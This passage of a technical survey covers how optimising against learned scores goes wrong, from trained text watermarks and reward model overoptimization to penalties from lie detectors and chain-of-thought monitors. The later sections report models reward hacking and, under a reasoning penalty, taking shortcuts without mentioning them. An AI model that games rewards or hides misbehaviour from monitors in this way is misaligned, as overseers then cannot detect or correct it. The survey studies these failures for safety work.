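If the network gives a low score to any text that contains hate speech, the reward for losing the mark goes up, although the network has learned nothing about the mark. An and colleagues describe this shortcut, and similar ones exist for the other edits. The network could recognise changed sentiment or the style of a machine paraphrase. Recognising paraphrases would also help with ordinary detection, because the marked text is itself a machine paraphrase, while the unmarked text is the original document.

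The table compares an ideal watermark with a network that only classifies edits. The scores are made up to show how the reward works.

| Text | Ideal watermark | Edit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1 | 1 |
| Marked, paraphrased | 1 | 1 |
| Marked, sentiment changed | 0 | 0 |
| Marked, hate speech added | 0 | 0 |
| Unmarked original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unmarked, paraphrased | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unmarked, sentiment changed | 0.5 | 0 |
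| Unmarked, hate speech added | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Reward without the last three terms** | **2** | **2** |
| **Full reward** | **2** | **0.5** |

Without the last three terms, the reward is the same for both networks. But an edit classifier would be a bad watermark detector, because if someone wrote an essay and had a program paraphrase it, the classifier would attribute the essay to the company's model.

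An and colleagues tested for this with 200 unmarked news texts. They edited each text in the three ways and measured how well the network's score separated the edited copies from the originals. Because none of these texts had a watermark, the AUC should have been about 0.5. For a network trained without the last three terms, it was high for paraphrases and near zero for the other two edits, so the network could recognise all three kinds of edit. Training with the full reward moved the AUCs closer to 0.5. An and colleagues describe the resulting network as less accurate at identifying edits, but they don't claim that it can't identify them.

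The reward suggests why the remedy might be incomplete. If the network lowers its score for every text with hate speech by 0.1, it gains 0.1 on the marked copy and loses 0.1 on the unmarked one. The penalty cancels the gain, so training neither encourages nor discourages the shortcut. For machine paraphrases, the penalty is too small. Raising all their scores by 0.1 gains 0.2, because the marked text and its paraphrase both benefit, and loses only 0.1. This is why the edit classifier in the table still gets 0.5 under the full reward, while a network that scores every text 0.5 gets zero. Doubling the weight of the penalty on unmarked paraphrases would remove the remaining incentive.

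The main results give some evidence that the trained network does respond to paraphrasing. Paraphrasing normally weakens a watermark because it replaces some of the green tokens. In one test on news text, it cut the AUC of the ordinary green-list watermark from 99.12% to 67.92%, but raised that of the trained watermark from 95.12% to 98.27%. The trained watermark's AUC rose in three of the four combinations of language model and dataset that An and colleagues tried. They could check whether the watermark causes this rise by using unmarked machine paraphrases, instead of original documents, as the unmarked texts in the detection test.

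### What the anchor does

An and colleagues also trained a network with D(u) in place of |D(u) − 0.5|, so that lower scores on unmarked originals earned more reward. In the conference version, they also tried other anchor values. The table gives AUCs as percentages, measured against unmarked originals. Higher values are better in the first two columns, and lower values are better in the last two.

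| Treatment of unmarked originals | Detection | After paraphrase | After sentiment change | After added hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, pushed down | 98.46 | 99.04 | 52.00 | 15.88 |
| Anchor at 0.3 | 96.94 | 96.41 | 37.01 | 0.57 |
| Anchor at 0.4 | 97.08 | 97.34 | 37.65 | 0.49 |
| Anchor at 0.5 | 97.30 | 95.11 | 31.81 | 1.31 |
| Anchor at 0.6 | 97.50 | 97.64 | 17.11 | 1.46 |
| Anchor at 0.7 | 97.98 | 97.71 | 13.89 | 0.94 |

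The anchor at 0.5 made detection slightly worse and resistance to spoofing much better by this measure. With the raw score, training pushes unmarked and spoofed texts towards the same low value, so spoofed texts have little room to score below unmarked ones. An anchor leaves that room, and a higher anchor leaves more. An anchor of 0.7 beat 0.5 in all four columns, so the neutral midpoint has no special advantage. An and colleagues warn that an anchor near 1 would leave too little room above it for marked text.

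The AUC after paraphrase is more than two points lower at 0.5 than at 0.4 or 0.6. This dip has no obvious cause, so differences of this size may be noise between training runs. The drop from 99.04% to 95.11% is therefore only weak evidence that anchoring harms robustness to paraphrase.

The practical value of a spoofing AUC far below 50% is also unclear. A company needs spoofed texts to stay under its detection threshold. If they scored exactly like unmarked texts, the AUC would be 50%, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would flag only 1% of them, so lowering their scores further would bring little practical benefit. But an AUC near 50% can also occur when some spoofed texts score very high and others very low. The share of spoofed texts flagged at a fixed threshold would distinguish these cases, but An and colleagues report only AUCs.

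An AUC near zero can also come from a small difference in scores, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose unmarked texts average 0.50 and texts with added hate speech average 0.47, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The AUC is then about 1.7%, although the averages differ by only 0.03. Anchoring makes this more likely because it pulls the scores of unmarked texts closer together. This might explain why, in the conference version, the AUC after added hate speech was still only 2.62% when An and colleagues removed the terms that reward low scores on spoofed marked text.

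### Changing the text or changing the score

Because the network both chooses the green list and computes the score, its gradient has two parts. The ordinary reinforcement learning part makes a green list more likely if the texts written with it earned a high reward. The direct part changes the scores the network gives to texts already written. When An and colleagues left out the direct part, the AUC after paraphrase fell from 95.11% to 78.64%. The AUC rose from 31.81% to 80.07% after a sentiment change, and from 1.31% to 59.85% after hate speech was added.

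The network had started from an earlier one that was trained to recognise changes of meaning, and that earlier network's two spoofing AUCs were both about 34% in the same test. Reinforcement learning alone therefore seems to have made spoofing easier, and the improvement came from changing the scores directly. Changing the scores is legitimate in a system that trains its detector, but it is also the easiest way to learn the shortcuts, so the penalties on unmarked text matter a lot.

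The reward contains no term for text quality, which An and colleagues list as a limitation, but the published measures show little damage. On news text with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the perplexity of the marked texts was 9.01, compared with 8.80 for the network that training started from. GPT-4o rated the quality of the marked texts at 2.824 out of 3, and that of texts with the ordinary green-list watermark at 2.830.

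The frozen language model probably explains much of this. Training can change which tokens are green, but the strength of the push towards them is fixed, which acts as a constraint outside the reward. This protects only partially, because a network could still favour tokens that fit badly. The method's perplexity on answers to questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 11.19, the highest of the six methods compared.

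### Training a writer and a separate detector in turn

An earlier method used two language models, one to write and one to detect. Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, trained them in alternation:

1. The detector first learns to give the original model's responses higher scores than human responses to the same prompts.
2. The program freezes the detector and trains the writing model to raise the detector's score.
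3. The program freezes the writing model, collects new responses from it, and trains the detector to separate them from human ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for 10,000 steps with the small model OPT-1.3B and 5,000 with Llama2-7B.

The language model and the detector are trained towards the same goal, which is to make marked text easier to tell from human text. To protect quality, Xu and colleagues subtract from the language model's reward 0.1 times the log of the ratio between the trained and original models' probabilities for the response. On average, this is a fixed-weight penalty on the KL divergence with the trained model first. For Llama2-7B they add a term for the other direction, with a weight of 0.01. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) notes that Xu and colleagues chose the weights by experiment, and derives a reward that only the optimal generator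 in its theory maximises.

A penalty on divergence limits how far the writing can change but not what the two models use as their signal. Suppose the original model opens one response in a thousand with a certain phrase. A model that always opens with it has a divergence of about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats per response, which gives a penalty of 0.69 at a weight of 0.1. The detector's score has no fixed maximum, so it could easily outweigh that penalty. The text would read well and the detector would work, but anyone could defeat it by deleting the opening phrase.

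On news text, the detector trained jointly with OPT-1.3B reached an AUC of 0.9985, and the one trained with Llama2-7B reached 0.9989. Most of that separation was ordinary detection of machine text, since when Xu and colleagues trained only the detector and left the language model unwatermarked, the AUC was already 0.9820 for OPT-1.3B and 0.9963 for Llama2-7B. But with the threshold set to catch 99% of OPT-1.3B's texts, training the language model as well cut the false positive rate from 34.6% to 0.9%. Perplexity also fell slightly, from about 11.6 to 11.2, so there was no sign of worse text on that measure.

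A watermark detector should also distinguish the marked model's text from other models' text. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human texts in the OPT-1.3B news test with text from Llama2-7B, the AUC fell from 0.9985 to 0.9053. It rose to 0.9994 after they added unmarked Llama2-7B text to the detector's training data. The original detector had partly learned to recognise machine writing in general, and the added text corrected this for Llama2-7B. Text from a third model might lower the AUC again.

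Xu and colleagues' robustness tests may have the same flaw that An and colleagues later found in their own reward. Xu and colleagues replaced some of the tokens in marked texts with random ones and trained the detector to still classify those texts as marked. After this training, the AUC hardly fell even with half the tokens replaced. However, they do not describe replacing tokens in the human texts too, so the detector may have learned to classify damaged text as marked. Damage this heavy is easy to recognise, whoever wrote the original text. Their training on paraphrased texts raises the same doubt.

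Zhao and colleagues later left the method out of their MarkTune comparison because it had not achieved meaningful detection on any of their datasets under ordinary sampling. They give no figures and do not explain the failure, but their test differs from the original in at least two ways. Xu and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and they gave their detector the prompt as well as the response, whereas Zhao and colleagues test without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also object that training-based watermarks generalise poorly and lack rigorous statistical guarantees. Users of a learned detector have to estimate its false positive rate from examples, and the estimate may be wrong for other kinds of text.

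*SWaRL* (2026) applies a similar method to computer code. It freezes the detector while the detector supplies the reward, and periodically retrains it to distinguish the model's recent output from reference code. The reward also includes a KL penalty and a score for passing unit tests. These tests check whether the code works, and their results don't depend on the detector.

### A watermark that incriminated innocent models

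Optimising detection can also produce false positives when the detector is a standard statistical test, if the program optimises the examples that the test uses. Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* while trying to detect copied models. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a model's decision, such as a change to a rejected loan application that would have got it approved. These explanations help applicants, but they also help anyone who wants to train an unauthorised copy of the model.

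Guo and colleagues add a small change, θ, to each explanation x before releasing it. A copy trained on the altered explanations should become more confident about them than about the unaltered ones. The test gives both versions to a suspect model and uses a paired t-test to compare its average confidence on each. It flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05.

To choose θ, the program simulates a copy, f, trained on the altered explanations, and maximises

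log f(x + θ) − log f(x)

The objective also subtracts a KL penalty that keeps the original model's predictions for the altered explanations close to those for the unaltered ones. In early experiments, the resulting test flagged models that had never used the explanations. The objective requires the simulated copy to be more confident about the altered version, but it doesn't require other models to be less so. The program can therefore choose changes that make almost any model trained on similar data treat an explanation as a clearer case for approval.

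The remedy was to simulate an innocent model, g, trained without the explanations, and subtract the same quantity for it:

λ · (log g(x + θ) − log g(x))

A change that raises confidence in both models now gains less. If the two terms have equal weight and confidence rises equally in both models, the gain is zero. An and colleagues' penalties on edited, unmarked text follow the same principle.

Guo and colleagues tested the remedy on credit records, using 50 models trained from ordinary queries without explanations. These models were also copies of the original, but they were not trained on the watermarked data.

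| Weight λ of the innocent-model term | Innocent models flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 0 of 50 |

The test detected every model trained on the explanations at all three weights, so a developer who checked only the true positive rate would have missed the problem.

The t-test's nominal 5% error rate applies only to models whose average confidence is the same for both versions of the explanations. Before the remedy, the optimisation had made innocent models' average confidence differ too, so the error rate did not protect them, and the test correctly found a difference that had nothing to do with copying. GaussMark avoids this because its null hypothesis covers every text written without knowledge of a random key. The innocent-model term reduces false positives but gives no such guarantee, and zero flags among 50 models is still compatible with a true false positive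 rate of up to about 6%.

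## Learned reward models: the same failure measured at scale

The watermark experiments each covered only a few settings, so they show only roughly when a rising score begins to do harm. Researchers have measured this more fully for reward models, the learned scorers that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. They have fitted curves to the rise and fall of quality and studied how those curves depend on the reward model's size and training data.

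### A score that estimates quality

To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a language model with a single numerical output, R, so that the probability of people preferring response a to response b is

1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

If response a scores 1 point higher than another response, the predicted chance that people prefer a is 73%. If it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the score has no natural zero.

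Training can raise R just as it can raise a detection statistic. But unlike a count of green tokens, R is only an estimate, and it is least reliable for texts that differ from the ones people compared. A developer who trains on a watermark score can check the text with a separate measure of quality, but one who trains on a reward model has already used the obvious measure as the objective and needs a better one to find out whether training went too far.

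### Replacing people with a larger model

Human judgements would be the better measure, but tracing a whole curve takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
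2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.
3. They optimised the output of a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, for a proxy's score.
4. They scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

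For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored well on both. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

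### Where the curves turn

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / (2β)

The KL divergence there is α²/(4β²), and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

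If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gold score there is 1.25, half of what it would be if the initial slope had continued. By d = 5 it has fallen back to its starting value. Halving β doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence needed to reach it.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

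R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite there.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

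Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted every proxy size and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the proxies were about equally useful at the start but the larger ones stayed useful for longer. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many comparisons did.

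The gold score of a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as that of the usual model, so the larger model did not over-optimise faster. It gained less because it started from a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after answers become longer than people want. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls.

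### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied w, the weight of the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model, using a proxy and a language model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same for every weight, including zero. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which they compare to early stopping.

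The penalty did improve the proxy score at a given KL divergence, without a measurable improvement in the gold score. Part of this follows from what the penalty optimises. If P(y) is the original model's probability of response y, the ideal solution to the penalised problem gives y a probability proportional to

P(y) · exp(R(y)/w)

No other model has a higher average proxy score at the same KL divergence. But the formula contains only the proxy score, so it favours an overrated response just as much as one that deserves the same score. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

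They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much the model changes from one recent version to the next, and they do not know why this seems to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a KL penalty tied to the base model gave MarkTune no measurable advantage over GaussMark at equal quality, though this comes from a different comparison.

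Lambert takes the opposite view in his 2026 book, writing that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps. He gives no measurement for this.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence in favour of the KL penalty. It compares a method of its own with several others, using GPT-4 as the judge. On requests for help answered by Llama3-8B, that method beat plain PPO 76% of the time and lost 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, it won 59% and lost 11%, so the penalty seems to have improved the final model. But the method also beat the model from before reinforcement learning by 72% to 9%, which suggests that plain PPO left the model no better than it started. If plain PPO had run well past its peak, stopping it earlier might have helped as much as the penalty did.

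A penalty can also stop training too soon. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the corresponding setting in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The paper measured quality by Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Weakening the restraint by a factor of 50 raised the best rating under the paper's gold model from 357 to 1,122, and raised the KL divergence recorded at the best point from about 0.06 to 0.89 nats. The strongest restraint had evidently kept the model far below the rating it could reach.

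Neither group compared penalised and unpenalised runs at the same KL divergence, so neither directly replicated nor refuted Gao and colleagues' result. The later work does confirm the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as DPO. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

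### When a KL penalty fails in principle

The section on penalties and constraints left open whether a KL limit can restrain a score with rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it depends on how rare those errors are compared with their size. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

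They split the reward into the true quality V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Incomes and stock market returns are familiar examples, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed. The argument starts from an original model whose rewards are heavy-tailed:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a desired gain in average reward, c.
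2. Change the model so that it produces outputs with rewards above t with probability c/t. Leave the relative probabilities within the high group and within the low group as they were.
3. The high outputs now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward.
4. If p(t) was the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore brings the KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes, while the average reward stays high.

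The table shows this calculation for c = 10. The original probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the gain costs about 10 nats whichever threshold is used. With the heavy tail, it becomes almost free.

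Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true quality V is light-tailed, a model whose KL divergence from the original model is near zero can't have a much different average V, so all the extra reward must come from the error. No penalty weight rules out such a model, and neither does any limit on KL divergence above zero.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average quality of the best solution grow without bound. This can fail if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality, V, is normally distributed and the proxy is unbiased, but its score is noisy when V is between −1 and 1 and exact otherwise. Selecting for very high rewards then picks almost entirely from the noisy range. They give the resulting average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because a higher V within that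 range still makes a high reward more likely. With either value, quality stops improving however high the reward goes.

Tests of two open reward models found no clear heavy tails. The rewards that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. A stronger search might find sequences with higher rewards, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed.

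Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and quality are not independent. The features that make a proxy overrate a response may also be ones people dislike. But they say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist. Reinforcement learning may never find them, because it can reward only outputs that the model already produces. A reward with a maximum, such as the green-list z-score, removes the problem. But capping a reward can cause trouble where extreme values matter. For example, a stock-trading program trained with a capped reward would learn to ignore huge losses.

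### Stopping each reward at a chosen level

A cap on the reward resembles a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as an extension of early stopping. Developers often combine several reward models that score different qualities, and each may stop being useful at a different point. Stopping the whole run also ends training on the rewards that could still be useful. The method instead constrains each reward so that it doesn't pass the point where it stops being useful, while also keeping the KL divergence small.

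The adaptive multiplier described earlier can do this if each reward has its own weight. Once a reward's average score passes its level, its weight falls, and if the weight becomes negative, training pushes that score back down. The other scores can keep rising meanwhile.

Finding the levels still requires the measurements of true quality that the reward models were meant to replace. In a laboratory, researchers can read the level off a gold model's curve. A company would need human ratings at several points in training, and might need them again whenever it changed a reward model.

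The constraint also applies to an average, so a few responses can still score extremely high. Capping each response's score would prevent this. Dai and colleagues object instead that the method, like a KL penalty, keeps the model close to its starting point even where the reward model is still reliable.

Most recent work on constrained preference training requires a score to stay above a minimum, not below a maximum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the standard form, which alternates between improving the language model and adjusting the multipliers, with a KL penalty throughout. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) used this kind of training to make responses safer while trying to keep their average helpfulness score above −0.647. The original model fell short of that target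 by 0.239, and the trained model by 0.0006. However, the helpfulness score came from a learned reward model, so meeting the target wouldn't establish that people would find the responses helpful. The program also only chose between two candidate responses to each prompt, which left it little room to exploit the reward model.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty proportional to the amount by which a learned safety cost exceeds its limit. Unlike a quadratic penalty, it reaches its full slope as soon as the model crosses the limit. A large enough weight can therefore hold the model exactly at the limit, although the penalty still enforces only what the learned cost measures.

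### How far the data can support optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to that question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

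Their theory treats the quality of a response as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The expected best of N independent draws is about s√(2 ln N) above the mean when N is large. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and nobody can choose well among responses about which the data contain no information. A KL limit of K nats imposes a similar ceiling. Together these give

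gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a response in the data would be a suitable answer to a new prompt.

The measured peaks grew as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so this experiment can't distinguish the two curves for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M. Results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the ideal solution to the KL-penalised problem, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses.

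More data therefore raises the useful KL limit very little. According to the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds ln 500, or 6.2 nats. The formula gives this increase but not the right starting value, because p is unknown in practice.

It also doesn't explain why quality falls. In the theory, the ideal proxy score is the expected quality given the data, and optimising that score harder can never reduce average quality. Past the useful limit, the gain levels off. Quality falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong, as learned proxies are. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the reward, which they list as future work.

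Raychev and colleagues trained language models to write stories. Their reward models were "generative" judges, which write out a verdict on two stories instead of giving each one a number. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave it immediately. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of Reddit votes on stories outside its training data.

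The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often, but they were usually worse to train on. In seven of eight comparisons, the language model reached a higher peak rating with a judge that answered immediately. Ratings fell from peak to finish by an average of 60 points with the immediate judges and 130 with the reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

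In one run with a trained reasoning judge, the language model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A run with an untrained version of the same judge finished at 542. In another test, a judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time was better to train on than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories evidently doesn't measure how reliable a judge remains once a language model is trained against it.

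The gold model also misses some flaws. In one configuration with high gold ratings, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalise a story because a thousand others start the same way. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare the best outputs of the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Optimisation against the proxies may have favoured features that the gold model also rates highly, since all of these models came from the same family and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because it measures departure from a larger model's preferences, not people's.

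### What developers use

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, limiting KL divergence from a reference model, measured on the trained model's own outputs, remains the most popular restraint in preference training, and that other methods often last only one generation of models. He regards over-optimisation as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. Its symptoms in chatbots have included stock phrases such as "Certainly!", needless hedging and flattery. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet".

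Some developers also add ordinary text prediction to the objective to recover performance lost on standard language tests, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. This is essentially the human-text penalty that worked best in MarkTune. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives a similar remedy from theory. It trains the language model against the least favourable reward model that the data allow, and finds that an ordinary fine-tuning loss has this effect implicitly.

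Another approach is to train several reward models and trust them only where they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested versions of this, including one that uses the lowest score any of the models gives. But reward models trained on the same data can all overrate the same output, and then even the lowest score is too high.

Dai and colleagues try to identify the outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. They train a single network both to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. If the language model generates a token that this network's predictions rule out at that point, their method gives the token the lowest possible value. Tokens that could have occurred in the data keep their usual value, so the language model can move far from its starting point as long as it generates only such tokens.

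Dai and colleagues first checked whether the proxy's scores are less reliable for responses containing unfamiliar tokens. For responses made up entirely of familiar tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons. For responses with any unfamiliar tokens, it agreed on 58.1%, not much better than guessing, and these responses became more common as training went on. This supports Gao and colleagues' explanation of why quality falls. Dai and colleagues report that their method outperformed the alternatives they tried. The method can't correct the proxy's errors on familiar responses, which affect about a quarter of those comparisons. And because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, someone has to choose how low a probability counts as impossible.

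Miao and colleagues look inside the network instead. The final layer of a language model takes in one list of numbers and puts out another, and they define energy loss as the sum of the absolute values in the first list minus the same sum for the second. It rose steadily during reinforcement learning in the models they tested, and rose most in responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking. Their method subtracts from the reward

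η · |E₀ − E|

where E is the current model's energy loss on a prompt, E₀ is the original model's and η is a fixed weight. Besides the results against PPO, it beat the lowest-score ensemble by 48% to 15% on the same requests for help, with the rest ties.

Energy loss is a detection statistic because it separates hacked responses from normal ones, and the penalty trains the model to keep it low. Miao and colleagues report that the responses GPT-4 classed as hacking disappeared along with the high energy loss. But a model might also learn to exploit the reward model without changing its energy loss, much as a model trained against a lie detector might learn to lie undetected. GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and judged the main comparisons, so hacking that it fails to recognise would be missing from both results.

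## Detectors of unwanted behaviour used in training

The energy-loss penalty of Miao and colleagues trains a model to lower a statistic instead of raising it. Developers can likewise train a model to lower its scores on detectors of lying, cheating or other behaviour they want to remove. But a lie detector only estimates whether a text is a lie, so its score can fall because the model lies less or because the detector misses more of its lies.

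### Two meanings of a low score

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are deceptive. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 180 of the deceptive answers and 8 of the honest ones. The developer then trains the model to reduce the number of flags. The table shows two possible results, with invented counts.

| | Before training | The model lies less | The detector misses more lies |
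|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Deceptive answers flagged | 180 | 18 | 20 |
| Honest answers flagged | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| **All flagged answers** | **188** | **28** | **28** |
| Deceptive answers not flagged | 20 | 2 | 180 |

The number of flagged answers falls from 188 to 28 whether the detector is missing lies or the model has become more honest. Reading the flagged answers would hardly help to tell these cases apart, because 18 of the 28 are deceptive in one case and 20 in the other. If experts instead checked a random 50 of the 972 answers that the detector passed, they would find about nine deceptive answers if the detector was missing lies, and usually none if the model had become more honest.

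A limit on quality loss can't show whether the trained model is honest either. A lie can be as fluent and varied as an honest answer, so perplexity, repetition and loss on human text could be the same for both. A KL limit can make dishonesty less likely by keeping the model near an honest starting point, but the developer still needs to check for it with a direct measure of dishonesty that wasn't used in training.

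### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

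Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

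The 61% fall is in wording, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell much less. Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts, 11 silent and 89 open. If the total grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the run ended with 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought that cheating had more than halved. This estimate is rough because the features are an imperfect substitute for a count of shortcuts.

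In a comparable run where the training signal was no longer computed from the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without any penalty on reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

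Anthropic has had similar accidents, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning.) Redwood Research warns that such accidents can hide misbehaviour, or make deliberate misbehaviour look unintended. Later models could also partly inherit the problem if developers start their training on the affected reasoning. Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on written reasoning, which limits the damage to its conclusions.

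### Using a lie detector to assign reviewers

A detector can also influence training without supplying a penalty. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a method called SOLiD ("scalable oversight via lie detectors"), in which a lie detector's output determines which answers get careful review.

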